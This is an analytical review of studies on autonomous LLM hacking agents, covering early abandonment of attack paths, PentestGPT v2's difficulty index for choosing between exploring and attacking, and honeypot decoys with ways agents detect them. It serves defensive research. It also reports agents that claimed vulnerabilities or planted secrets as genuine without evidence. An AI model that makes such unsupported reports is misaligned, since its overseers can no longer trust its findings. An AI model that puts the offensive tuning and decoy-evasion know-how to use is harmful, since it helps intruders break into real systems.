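Few studies count early switching. Li and colleagues come close with a category they call premature abandonment, in which an agent correctly identifies a viable attack path but stops or switches before exploiting the vulnerability. They read 56 runs that failed to gain full control of a machine. The runs came from three systems, each tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on ten Hack The Box machines released after the models' training data ended. A run could carry several labels. The percentages they report correspond to these counts, where PentestGPT v2 is the successor that Deng and colleagues built in 2026:

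| System | Failed runs | Premature abandonment | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Code | 20 | 6 | 11 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 19 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 56 | 12 | 29 |

The 12 cases are not all early switches, because the definition also covers an agent that simply stops. Claude Code probably stopped often. It issued far fewer commands than PentestGPT v2 on most machines and opened few branches, and Li and colleagues say it ended its runs too soon. MazeRunner's four cases are more likely to include real switches, since its reviewer session can recommend a change of path. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unclear tool output, network timeouts and repeated exploit failures can still cause a wrong move.

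PentestGPT v2 abandoned the fewest viable paths but made the most planning errors, many of them long sequences of redundant commands. This fits a trade-off between abandoning paths too early and staying on them too long, though 17 to 20 runs per system are too few to establish one. The model may also matter, since nine of the 12 abandonments occurred in runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three in runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, but that difference could be chance.

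Giving up is easier to study on a task with known answers. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tests whether a model can find the files that contain a vulnerability in a large codebase, using at most 15 commands and without attacking anything. In 16.9% of failures, the model stopped after three or fewer commands without giving an answer, sometimes after a malformed tool call or trouble reading the layout of the code. Other models rarely declined to answer and often submitted the wrong files. Models with similar scores failed in these different ways, so the average rate of giving up is a poor guide to any one model.

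### Naming the right attack and doing something else

Koyalwar describes a real counterpart to agent F in *Watching Agents Work*, an audit he presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2026. He works for the security company ProjectDiscovery, so this is a vendor's own study. Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, reported the findings for the trade press without checking them independently.

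Koyalwar tested four open-weight models (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2) and Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.8 on 54 deliberately vulnerable websites, after discarding six broken ones from an original 60. The models got a minimal instruction to attack the site, with no source code or hints.

In one run, the agent named the published vulnerability and the technique for exploiting it three times in forty turns, but did something else each time. It never began the attack, so calling this early switching would be misleading. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) has a related category for agents that found the correct vulnerability but spent their budget on a different one from their own list. Such an agent might look fixated from its commands alone, even though the correct vulnerability was on its list.

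Koyalwar gives two possible reasons why a model that knows the attack still fails. It may be unable to carry the attack out, or it may be able to but not do so in that particular run. He tried to tell these apart with two measurements, but they disagreed by a factor of about five, and he leaves the question open. A simpler possibility is that the model's action did not match its thought, a problem Gioacchini and colleagues reported in *AutoPenBench*.

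A reviewer can spot this behaviour only by comparing the agent's reasoning with its commands. Koyalwar could do that for the open-weight models, which output their full reasoning. For the Anthropic models he had only a summary, which left out most of what he needed. Counts of this behaviour will therefore tend to be too low for closed models.

### What the 46 failures are

Koyalwar read all 54 failures in what he calls the admissible set and compared each with the raw logs. In 46 of them the agent had attacked the right bug but could not finish the attack, and in one it had failed to discover the vulnerability.

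It is unclear what Koyalwar's figure of 54 counts. It matches the number of usable websites, but it cannot be the number left unsolved, since the open models together solved 52 of them and the Anthropic models 48. He seems to mean 54 failed runs, because he refers to "the other fifty-three" after setting aside the one discovery failure. But there should have been more failed runs than that. Kimi K3 solved 45 websites and failed on nine. Two models from another family solved 32 and 26, so they failed on 22 and 28 if they attempted all 54. These three models alone would account for 59 failures, and he tested others.

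The 54 failures may therefore be a selection, perhaps one failed run for each website, but Koyalwar does not explain how he arrived at them. He classifies only 47 of them, one in one group and 46 in the other, and leaves seven unclassified. The run that named the technique three times may be one of the seven, because by his account it never attacked the right bug. He does not mention anyone else checking his labels.

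Even so, the broad result is plausible, because a separate study with a clearer unit of counting found much the same. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama gave Claude Code and Codex CLI 28 competition challenges that required breaking into a running program. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and the competitions took place after both models' training data ended. Claude Code found the vulnerability in 27 challenges and solved 11. Codex CLI found it in 26 and solved 16. The agents failed 29 times in total, and in 26 of those failures (90%) they had found the vulnerability. The corresponding share in Koyalwar's audit is 46 out of 54, or 85%.

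Neither figure measures how often agents switch too early, because "attacked the right bug and failed" includes both giving up too soon and persisting too long. One of Koyalwar's agents worked out the whole attack but failed because it did not encode an ampersand, which websites use to separate form fields. Another read the correct server name in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one. The second agent clearly did not give up too easily, but we would have to read the first agent's trace to tell whether it did.

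Fujiwara and colleagues describe the same mixture. In some challenges, an agent went straight from the vulnerability to the final step without learning where the program kept its data in memory. The attack crashed, and the agent had to redesign it from the start. In another challenge, the first step of Claude Code's attack silently damaged the program's memory. Claude Code did not recognise the cause and kept retrying the same approach.

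An agent may also attack the right bug but misunderstand what it allows. *AXE* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a report of a vulnerability's location, and examines 25 of its failures. In 15 of them, the agent had misread what the vulnerability permits. For example, it might treat a flaw as a way to read files when the flaw also allowed it to create or delete them. Such an agent could test the wrong attack thoroughly and then move on, and a reviewer could reasonably call that switch either early or overdue.

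Koyalwar also concludes that a more methodical survey would not have made the failed runs succeed. Most successful runs began with the model guessing the exact vulnerability, and he found that guessing was cheaper and faster than surveying the site systematically. Committing to a first guess appears to be a good strategy on websites like these, but it is a poor one for targets with long attack paths, where the first guess decides much less of the outcome.

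### Three runs on Enigma

Agent G's behaviour appeared when Lovelace and colleagues tried Enigma, a Hack The Box machine with several services and a much longer attack path than Bob or Tr0ll. They ran Claude Opus 5 against it three times in their autonomous harness, allowing 60 supervisor decisions per run and four attempts at each task. All three runs used up their decisions without gaining any access to the machine.

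Each run produced 56 to 59 tasks. One was a discovery task, 24 to 26 were enumeration tasks and 27 to 32 were tests. The final records of two runs contain no exploitation tasks. The third run has four, none of which gave the agent access.

This record is slightly incomplete because the target's host crashed during one run, and when Lovelace and colleagues restored the saved state, they lost an exploitation task that the supervisor had already selected. They don't identify the run, so the supervisor may have selected an exploitation task in one of the two runs recorded without one.

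These are the three runs with no repeated tasks by the strict count, so the agent was not looping. It returned to a service only after recording new evidence. This is also evidence against the simplest form of forgetting, since a supervisor that had forgotten its earlier work would probably order the same work again. The supervisor kept dividing its work on the same two exposed parts of the machine into smaller questions. PentestGPT's maintainers saw the same over-decomposition in their own run on Enigma.

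Lovelace and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in planning rather than memory, but their count only detects forgetting that leads to repeated work. Suppose the supervisor learned a username in task 8 and found the place to use it in task 40. If the username had dropped out of view by then, the supervisor might never connect the two, and it would keep asking new questions without repeating old ones. Lovelace and colleagues say that Enigma is long enough for early findings to leave the supervisor's view. They propose running it again with their memory layer switched on, which would test whether forgetting contributes to the problem.

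It is also unclear whether the agent had anything to attack. Enigma was still an active machine, and Lovelace and colleagues did not score its runs against a checklist of steps as they did for Bob and Tr0ll. Someone with the solution could judge whether the record at decision 20 already justified an attempt. Without the solution, an agent that never commits looks the same as one that has not yet found the way in. Tests and attacks are also hard to separate, because testing a suspected weakness can come close to attacking it, and about half the tasks were tests.

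The harness does allow an agent to commit to an attack. With Claude Opus 4.8, it solved Metasploitable 2 in exactly three decisions every time, and one run on Bob handled the whole escalation to administrator rights as a single exploitation task. These machines have public walkthroughs that the model may have seen in training. An agent that partly remembers the solution can choose the right attack early, which may be why over-decomposition appeared only on the machine without a public walkthrough. This is a guess, because the model and the limits also differed.

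Deng and colleagues found over-decomposition, reconnaissance that never became an attack, in 12% of failed traces and premature commitment in 16%. The 12% comes from five systems and includes models as old as GPT-4o, while all three Enigma runs used one harness and a model from 2026. Together, these results suggest that over-decomposition does not require a particular harness or an old model. They cannot be combined into a rate for current agents, because Lovelace and colleagues chose a single machine for its length.

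### Rare or hard to see

Li and colleagues labelled 29 of their 56 failed runs as planning errors and 12 as premature abandonment. A planning error in their scheme is any pursuit of a wrong or imaginary attack from which the agent does not recover, so the category includes much more than fixation. The counts therefore don't show whether agents stay on bad paths more often than they leave good ones.

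Other studies could not have found early switching even if it was common, because a reviewer who noticed it would have had to file it under something else. Deng and colleagues (2026) do not include it in their list of planning failures, and Lovelace and colleagues have a category for failing to change approach but none for changing it too soon.

Some scoring rules also treat persistence as an error. Li and colleagues counted a command as invalid if it tried another variation of an exploit after three consecutive failures. On the invented server, a fourth attempt at the unreliable exploit would count as invalid even though it might well succeed. They also counted commands that strayed far from the known solution, which would catch some early switches but also agents that were sensibly checking an alternative.

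Fixation is easier to notice in a trace than early switching. Forty-seven failed attempts at one password take up most of a transcript, whereas an early switch may appear only as one error message followed by a different approach. Early switches are even easier to miss in successful runs. Li, Lovelace and Deng all looked for mistakes in failed runs, so they would not count an agent that left the right path, spent thirty turns elsewhere and came back. Such detours appear to be common. When the developers of Intentest, the agent in *Staying on the Attack Path*, added guidance that steered it away from unlikely branches, it solved the same tasks in fewer rounds.

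A fair comparison would also need different denominators for fixation and early switching, because any agent can fixate on a wrong path, but only one that has found a workable path can leave it too early. Suppose 50 runs fail, and the agent finds the right path in only 20 of them. If it leaves that path early in 10 of those 20, early switching affects 20% of all failures but half of the runs in which it was possible. Koyalwar's audit and the work of Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that on short web targets and competition challenges, most failing agents find the right bug, so they could leave it too early.

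So far, reviewers have reported early switching less often than fixation, but that does not mean agents do it less often.

### Proving that a switch came too early

A published solution shows that a path works, which is necessary but not enough to conclude that an agent abandoned it too early. The agent might have been unable to complete it. PentestGPT v2 dropped the correct service on a machine called PlayerTwo after three failed attempts, but nobody knows whether more attempts would have succeeded. There may also be other solutions. Koyalwar found that half of successful runs departed from the intended route, some by using a different exploit, so an agent that leaves the published path may still succeed.

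Leaving a workable path is not always a serious mistake. Suppose agent E has used four turns on one failed exploit and has 36 left. If it stays, it can try nine more times, and a working exploit would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If it leaves for the login page, it has no chance. If it leaves for the folder and uses the password correctly, it gets in after 12 turns. Whether leaving was a mistake therefore depends on whether staying would have given the agent a better chance than what it did next, with the same budget.

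Replays could test whether an agent switched too early. A researcher would save the state of the target and the agent's history at the moment the agent left a path, then restart from that point many times. In half of the replays the agent would be free to leave, and in the other half the harness would keep it on the path for a set number of turns. If the agent reached the goal clearly more often when kept on the path, the switch came too early.

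An instruction to stay can bias the experiment by hinting to the agent that its path is right. If researchers replay only departures from good paths, staying will always look like the better choice. They would also have to replay departures from dead ends, with the same instruction, and see what the agent loses by spending extra turns there.

Cost is the other obstacle. By a standard calculation, telling a 60% success rate from a 30% one takes about 42 replays in each group, or 84 for one departure. Deng and colleagues report median costs for PentestGPT v2 of $0.18 for an XBOW challenge and $28.50 for GOAD. If each replay covers half a run, the 84 replays would cost about $8 on XBOW and $1,200 on GOAD. The experiment is therefore much more expensive on targets like GOAD, where the choice of path matters most, than on XBOW challenges, which offer few paths.

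In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against one server with three known weaknesses. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, declared the job finished too early in 52 of its 100 runs, usually after breaking into one or two of the services. It broke into all three in 25 other runs, so the remaining weaknesses were within its reach. This is good evidence that the model stopped too soon, but not that it switched approaches too early. It is also a single-author study of older models, and the harness probably influenced the result, because it told the model to move to the next phase after three consecutive turns in one attack phase but set no such limit on reconnaissance.

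When Fujiwara and colleagues reran eight of the hardest challenges and gave each agent the logs of its own earlier failures, the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. They credit the improvement to agents correcting their strategy, which suggests that some of the earlier paths were worth abandoning. Doubling the time limit on unsolved challenges also raised Claude Code's total solves from 11 to 16 and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23. Some of those extra successes may have come from paths that the original time limit had cut short, and others from the luck of a fresh attempt. The agents did not resume from the point where they had left a path, so the results don't show how many came from each.

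*ATOBench* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It compares pairs of runs by the same model on the same target, matched by stage rather than by turn number. In only one run of each pair, the researchers alter the target's responses to hide the evidence of a real vulnerability. In one pair with Qwen3.7-Max, the agent that saw true responses bypassed the login at turn 9. The other agent got empty results, spent turns 8 to 20 varying the same attack, and continued for 85 actions in total. Its final report claimed the vulnerability without supporting evidence. In this pair at least, repeated failures did not make the model abandon a real vulnerability too early.

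Researchers could use the same method to test early switching directly. They could make the first attempt on a working path fail with a trivial error, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many agents try that path again.

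## Estimating whether an attack path is worth pursuing

An agent that knew how much work each path still needed would avoid most of these mistakes. It would leave the login page early and give the print service another try. Deng and colleagues argue that current agents have no such estimate, and that most failures on long attacks follow from this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents fail even when they have the tools they need. These are the planning failures, 58% of the 200 failed traces.
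2. Planning failures share one root cause: agents do not estimate the difficulty of a path while they work on it.
3. Better models will not remove the cause, because it comes from the structure of a penetration test.
4. Agents whose harness supplies the estimate make far fewer planning failures.

A single cause explains some of these failures better than others. An agent that can't tell a 3-step path from a 30-step one has little reason to leave the longer one, and an agent that can't judge when it has enough evidence may keep surveying forever. Forgetting is harder to explain this way. Deng and colleagues say that agents forget because they don't track how full their context is, but an agent that knew its context was full would still have lost a password it had found earlier. They fixed forgetting with a separate database of findings, which helped about as much on long targets as the difficulty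 estimate did, so there seem to be two causes.

The claim about better models also needs separate support, since the pooled traces don't separate failures by model. The best evidence is that the remedy still worked with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On GOAD, the new system took over three or four of the five hosts, depending on the model and settings, while four older systems took over two at most. Newer models therefore still benefited from the harness, though this result alone doesn't show which part of it helped.

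### The difficulty index

The new system, PentestGPT v2, stores its attack paths as a tree outside the conversation and computes a difficulty index for each branch:

index = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

All four quantities lie between 0 and 1, and a higher index means a harder branch.

- *H* is the number of steps remaining, relative to the other branches. The model estimates the steps for each active branch, and the harness rescales the estimates so that the shortest branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
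- *E* is the strength of the evidence. The harness scores each finding along the branch and takes the average. A working password or command access scores 1.0, a confirmed vulnerability with a public exploit 0.8, a plausible weakness such as a matching software version 0.5, and a service or page with no sign of a weakness 0.3.
- *C* is the share of the context window in use, the window being the amount of text the model can take in at once.
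- *S* is the success rate on the branch so far, with Laplace smoothing. This normally means (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), so an untried branch starts at 0.5 and a branch with three failures and no successes has 0.2.

Deng and colleagues use relative steps because models estimate absolute step counts badly. In a pilot with 50 traces from GOAD, GPT-4o's estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, on a network where a whole attack takes five to ten. But the estimates were in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect).

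This result does not fit well with the claim that agents cannot tell an easy path from a hard one, because GPT-4o could rank distances to the goal fairly well once researchers asked it to. Older harnesses may never have prompted models for such estimates. The pilot also cannot show whether a model recognises a dead end, the case that matters most here, because a dead end has no number of remaining steps to estimate.

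Relative steps can even make a dead end look easy. Suppose the model expects the invented server's login page to take 2 steps, the print service 4 and the shared folder 12. Their values of *H* are 0, 0.2 and 1, so the login page, which is a dead end, gets the best value, and the shared folder, the only path that is sure to work, gets the worst.

The harness uses the index to choose between exploring and committing. Above 0.6, the agent gathers more information about the branch. Below 0.3, it attacks. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the harness gives the model the index and its four parts, and the model chooses. If the index is above 0.8 after three attempts, the harness prunes the branch, and the agent stops working on it. The harness reconsiders a pruned branch if the agent later finds credentials that the branch needed.

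The middle band probably covers many decisions. In the paper's example, the agent has found a web server, matched its version to known weaknesses, found a login form and confirmed a database flaw. The average evidence score is 0.475, which Deng and colleagues consider enough to start attacking. But if the branch is untried and the context window is 10% full, the index is 0.28 before *H* adds anything, so it stays below 0.3 only if this is almost the shortest branch. Otherwise the choice goes back to the model, which can use these numbers to decide.

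The harness picks the next branch with a modified version of UCB, an algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has tried less often. The harness replaces UCB's success rate with a "promise" score, which starts as the model's guess and falls with each failure. It also subtracts half the difficulty index from each branch's total.

### One branch through nine failures

This example applies the published formula to invented values to estimate how long this harness would keep guessing passwords at the login page. Neither the example nor its arithmetic comes from the paper. The agent knows only that the page exists, so *E* is 0.3. The context window starts 10% full, and each failed round of guessing fills another 5%.

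| Failures | *S* | *C* | Index if *H* = 0.5 | Index if *H* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

With *H* at 0.5, the model at first decides whether to guess. On the fifth failure the index just passes 0.6, and the harness makes the agent gather information instead. Agent D, which spent 34 turns guessing, would have done much better with this rule. But the harness would never prune the branch, because the index cannot exceed 0.76 with these values of *H* and *E*.

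With *H* at 1, the index starts above 0.6, so the agent would survey the page before attacking it. The index passes 0.8 on the ninth failure, but only because the context window has filled up. If the window is 40% full and the success rate is exactly zero, the index is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.79, so the harness keeps a branch that scores as badly as possible on every other measure. The evidence term, 0.21, cannot go any higher because 0.3 is the lowest evidence score in the paper's appendix. With smoothing, the index at 40% is 0.75 after three failures and 0.79 after 47.

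The harness starts compressing the history as the window approaches 40% full. If compression kept it there, the harness would never prune anything. But it cuts the history hard only beyond 70%, so the window probably fills further on long runs. After three failures, the window must be more than 65% full before the index passes 0.8. Two agents with identical failures on the same path could therefore get different answers because one had read more text. This makes some sense, since an agent with little room left should be choosier, but the amount of room left doesn't show how promising the path is.

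Good evidence makes pruning even harder. If the average evidence score is two-thirds or more, the index cannot pass 0.8. An agent that found a service (0.3), confirmed a database flaw (0.8) and extracted password hashes (1.0) has an average of 0.7. It could then fail to crack those hashes indefinitely without the harness pruning the branch, because the evidence score reflects completed steps and is little guide to whether the next one can work. The 0.6 threshold could still send the agent back to gathering information. Deng and colleagues say this is how PentestGPT v2 got past the password cracking on Falafel.

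### Tests of the index

The paper reports that planning failures fell from 58% to 27% once agents had difficulty assessment, while the rate of capability gaps did not change. This is the strongest figure for the claim that the estimate fixes planning failures, but it appears only in the paper's introduction, without a table or a count. The 58% is a share of the 200 failed traces. The 27% cannot be the same kind of share, because planning failures at 27% and capability gaps at an unchanged 42% would account for only 69% of failures.

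The numbers would fit if Deng and colleagues gave the 200 failed tasks to improved agents and 31% then succeeded. But agents often succeed on a second try without any improvement. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a July study of general coding agents, reports two passes over the 104 XBOW challenges with the same agent and model. The agent failed 34 challenges in the first pass and solved 11 of those (32%) in the second. Second tries would probably succeed less often on GOAD, but the drop still means little without a control group of unimproved agents that also tried again.

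The component-by-component test is more informative. Each row adds something to the system in the row above, using GPT-5.2 in thinking mode:

| System | XBOW | PentestGPT machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a plain shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus tools and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus tree search and difficulty index | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

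On GOAD, tools made no difference but the planning components did, as expected from the argument. The gains were small in absolute terms, though, with planning adding one host and memory adding another. On the PentestGPT machines, the planning step added two, but results vary by about one machine between trials. The test also added the tree and the index at the same time, so we can't tell from it whether agents need an estimate of difficulty or only a search that keeps returning to neglected branches.

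Suppose an agent has tried the login page five times and the other two openings once each. The UCB bonus is 0.88 for the login page and 1.97 for each of the others, a difference of 1.09. Five failures raise the login page's index by about 0.12, and the harness subtracts half of that, or 0.06. Nearly all of the push toward the other openings therefore comes from the ordinary UCB algorithm.

Deng and colleagues tested removing this subtraction, and it mattered more than the example suggests. On 30 retired Hack The Box machines, the agent completed 68.4% of sub-tasks without it and 73.8% with it, and the share of steps on which it backtracked rose from 12% to 34%. The subtraction may matter mostly when branches have had similar numbers of tries. They chose the settings on these same machines, so the 5.4-point gain is probably a little too high. This is also only a partial test, because the index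 still controlled pruning and the choice between exploring and attacking. A cleaner test would keep the tree and replace the index with a fixed limit on attempts.

The same machines provide a rare measurement of leaving too early and staying too long in one experiment. For each pruning rule, they counted the workable branches that the harness wrongly pruned and the attempts it wasted on hopeless ones:

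| Pruning rule | Wrongly pruned | Wasted attempts | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7, at least 2 attempts | 8.4% | 2.1 | 71.2% |
| Above 0.7, at least 3 attempts | 5.2% | 3.4 | 72.4% |
| Above 0.8, at least 3 attempts | 2.8% | 4.1 | 73.8% |
| Above 0.8, at least 4 attempts | 1.9% | 5.8 | 73.2% |
| Above 0.9, at least 3 attempts | 1.2% | 6.9 | 72.1% |

A more patient rule wastes more attempts but loses fewer good branches. These effects nearly cancel, so completion changes by less than three points. The last row of the table is puzzling because it shows wrongly pruned branches, though the rule should hardly ever prune anything at that threshold. With 0.3 as the lowest evidence score, the index can pass 0.9 only if the context window is more than 95% full, and the harness cuts the history well before that. Either the software computes a term differently from the paper, or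 the column counts something besides pruning by this rule.

The index did change how the agent searched, at least compared with the original PentestGPT. These are averages over the 13 PentestGPT machines:

| Measure | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Steps into a path before switching | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Steps that backtracked | 8% | 34% |
| Successful switches | 0.4 | 2.6 |

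An agent that switches after 5.1 steps could be leaving good paths too early. Successful switches grew faster than the number of branches, which is some evidence against this. But Deng and colleagues do not define a successful switch, and the two systems also differ in their tools and memory.

Independent results are less favourable. In Li and colleagues' comparison of three systems, PentestGPT v2 made the most planning errors. They defined planning errors broadly and used different models, but this is still a poor result for a system designed to prevent planning failures.

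### Difficult or hopeless

PlayerTwo, the one PentestGPT machine that v2 could not solve, shows a limit that Deng and colleagues acknowledge. The machine runs a game service that uses its own undocumented protocol. The agent correctly identified this service and began fuzzing it, which means sending unusual messages to see how it reacts. Three attempts failed. The model could not predict how many steps an unfamiliar protocol would take, so its estimate was high. The index rose, and the harness pruned the branch.

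The rule's designers say it worked as intended. A low success rate is meant to signal a hopeless path, but the index cannot distinguish a path that needs a new idea from one that leads nowhere, because both produce repeated failures, weak evidence and a long estimate. The agent also searches a library for relevant techniques, but for a new problem the library contains none.

The account is hard to reconcile with the published formula. Even with *H* at 1 and *E* at 0.3, the index passes 0.8 after three failures only if the context window is about two-thirds full. The paper does not give the index's value when the harness pruned the branch.

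Pruning also doesn't account for the agent's other options. If every other path has failed and 20 turns remain, PlayerTwo's service is worth trying even at a 5% chance of success. As the paper describes it, the harness reopens a pruned branch when the agent finds new credentials, but not when the alternatives run out. The agent can therefore run out of things to try with budget left, even though it has already identified the right target.

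The measure of success could also be improved by counting what the agent learns from failures. The promise score gives half credit for a partial success, but neither it nor the success rate includes this information. A fuzzing attempt that fails with an unfamiliar error may reveal how the protocol works, while a refused password reveals almost nothing.

A live competition gave similar results on machines with no public solutions. PentestGPT v2 entered a Hack The Box season from May to August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two rated "insane". It ran out of paths to search on the three it failed. The results make it unlikely that the system merely remembers solutions, but they don't show whether the index helped, because no version without it took part.

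### Decoys

The index is reliable only if the target's responses are genuine. Defenders sometimes set up a honeypot, a fake system that attracts intruders and records what they do. Suppose the invented server has one as a fourth opening. It displays an outdated version number (0.5), a scanner confirms the flaw (0.8), and a planted password works (1.0), so the average evidence score is 0.77. After three successful steps *S* is 0.8, the context window is 20% full, and *H* is 0 because the agent seems to be nearly there. The index is 0.15, well below the threshold of 0.3, so the harness would commit to the honeypot. Deng and colleagues say that PentestGPT v2 cannot tell whether a convincing weakness is genuine or a trap.

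Experiments suggest that a decoy draws few agents away from a real weakness when both are available. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) put a web page with a genuine database flaw next to a fake page whose responses adapted to the attacker. They tested eight hacking agents, each with two models, and ran each pairing three times. The agents reached the real target in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without the decoy and in 38 of 48 (79.2%) with it.

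Two of the eight agents account for six of the eight lost successes. AIDA and Claude Code, both running Claude models, succeeded in every run, but three runs per combination are too few to rank the agents. The decoy was also designed to obtain the attacker's own access key, and did so in nine runs. Wang and colleagues report that the models behind AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT identified this as an attempt to steal credentials and refused.

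Whether a decoy fools an agent seems to depend heavily on where it is placed. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small local model a target with a real leaked key and several decoys beside it. In two sessions, one with fixed decoys and one with adaptive ones, the model read the key, exported the protected records in six calls and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a planted one that revealed anyone who used it. Another small model used the planted key in 19 of 20 sessions.

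The planted key caught intruders but prevented no additional exports. The model exported the records in all 20 sessions when the leak was open, and in none when Ghifiardi closed it, with or without the bait. These models have 4 to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most hacking agents, and the task instructions specified which routes to look at. The result is still useful for thinking about dead ends. An agent with a working path has no reason to explore the traps, but it can mistake a trap for the path if the trap is somewhere it has to look.

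*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that leaves the attacker with a false success. A language model reads the application's code in advance and plans fake pages and credentials. Once an attacker touches one, or attacks a part of the site the plan marked as risky, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the site. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real site on 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and on 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals have used, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and went from 20 break-ins to 0 on the same tasks.

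Those numbers do not measure how easily the agents fell for decoys, because the router moved them to a copy of the site even after an ordinary attack on a risky page. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defence, its exploit worked on the copy, so the agent saw no sign of failure. Any score based on results would have been excellent, even though the path was a dead end that could no longer reach the real site.

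ARTEX's reports provide better evidence of false beliefs. On 30 of 120 tasks, it reported a planted fake secret as genuine, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. Its instructions told it to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to verify them. In five runs it correctly labelled one item as a decoy but reported another fake as real.

More specific instructions may work better. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time without the list. Such a list can only help with honeypots that resemble known ones.

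Agents can also check whether their actions have effects outside the suspect system. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini a pool of 12 vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots. With no stopping rule, the agent spent an average of $0.50 on model use for each honeypot it entered. A simple rule reduced this to $0.44. A detector that ran a few commands and then tested whether the machine could send data to an outside collector reduced it to $0.04.

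The detector made no mistakes in the 16 cases Xie and colleagues tested, partly because they had configured the network so that genuine machines could reach the collector and honeypots could not. Real company servers often block outgoing connections too, so an agent with this rule would switch away from them early, mistaking them for fakes.

Their tests also show that attractive evidence can mislead. When the agent ranked its targets before entering any of them, ranking by the severity of their apparent vulnerabilities put fewer genuine machines at the top than a random order would. Adding a score for signs of a honeypot put genuine machines in the first three places. With a $5 budget, the full system got into 3.66 genuine machines on average, compared with 3.00 when the agent split its budget equally and 2.33 when it chose at random. The test was small, with only four machines the agent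 could break into and three trials per budget, and the advantage over an equal split was less than one machine.

### General coding agents without an index

Two studies in 2026 found that general coding agents come close to specialised systems and sometimes match them. If the lack of a difficulty estimate were holding agents back, agents without one should do much worse.

In May 2026, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues tested three of their own harnesses on 30 XBOW challenges (*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*). The simplest was a single agent. The second added an evaluator that reviewed each action before it ran, and the third also had a planner. With GPT-5, each harness solved 19 challenges at least once in three runs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, solved 19 in its only run. The best of the three specialised harnesses averaged 17.7 per run, so Claude Code did slightly better. But it ran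 on Claude Opus 4.5, so the model may account for the difference.

The planner was more consistent than the single agent, solving 16 challenges in all three runs compared with 12. It also cost less, at $0.59 per challenge compared with $1.26 for Claude Code. Bouchari and colleagues found that failed runs with the planner tended to end at around 40 of the 50 steps allowed, while the single agent often used all 50. So planning saved effort on dead ends without any numerical index.

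In one failed run, the single agent found a way past a website's filter by step 31, then left it and searched the site's image files for the flag until its steps ran out. An evidence score should have favoured attacking through the filter, but that was probably a dead end for this agent. No agent in the study solved any challenge of this type, because the attack needed a web browser and none of them had one.

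*Baselines Before Architecture* compares OpenAI's Codex, used as shipped, with PentestGPT v2's published results. Codex solved an average of 67.3% of XBOW challenges with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. PentestGPT v2's published score of 85% with GPT-5.2 is the best of three trials. Its average was 83%, about three points above Codex with the same model. Its highest score with any model was 91%, with Claude Opus 4.5.

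These results also cast doubt on the component test. Its baseline, GPT-5.2 with a plain shell, solved 54% of XBOW. Codex with the same model solved 79.8%, more than the 77% reached in the test after adding tools, tree search and the index. A large part of the apparent gain may therefore come from a weak baseline. The comparison isn't exact, because the July study did not rerun PentestGPT v2, repaired about 40 of the challenges and used different spending limits.

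Extra security instructions did not help Codex either. Two versions of a security prompt lowered its score with GPT-5 and raised its costs.

Deng and colleagues published before both studies, so their paper doesn't respond to either directly, but it suggests a defence. They expected specialised designs to matter less on XBOW as models improve, because its challenges take one to three steps and mostly test tools and knowledge. Their case for the index depends on longer attacks, which neither study of coding agents includes. This defence is fair, but it leaves a difference of one or two hosts on GOAD as the best evidence for the index, and nobody has yet published a GOAD run by a strong coding agent with the same model.

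Li and colleagues' tests on recent Hack The Box machines come closest to that comparison, and Claude Code had only one more failed run than PentestGPT v2. These machines need longer attacks than the XBOW challenges, so the index should have had a chance to help. A run counted as failed if it fell short of full control, so the count would miss an advantage in partial progress.

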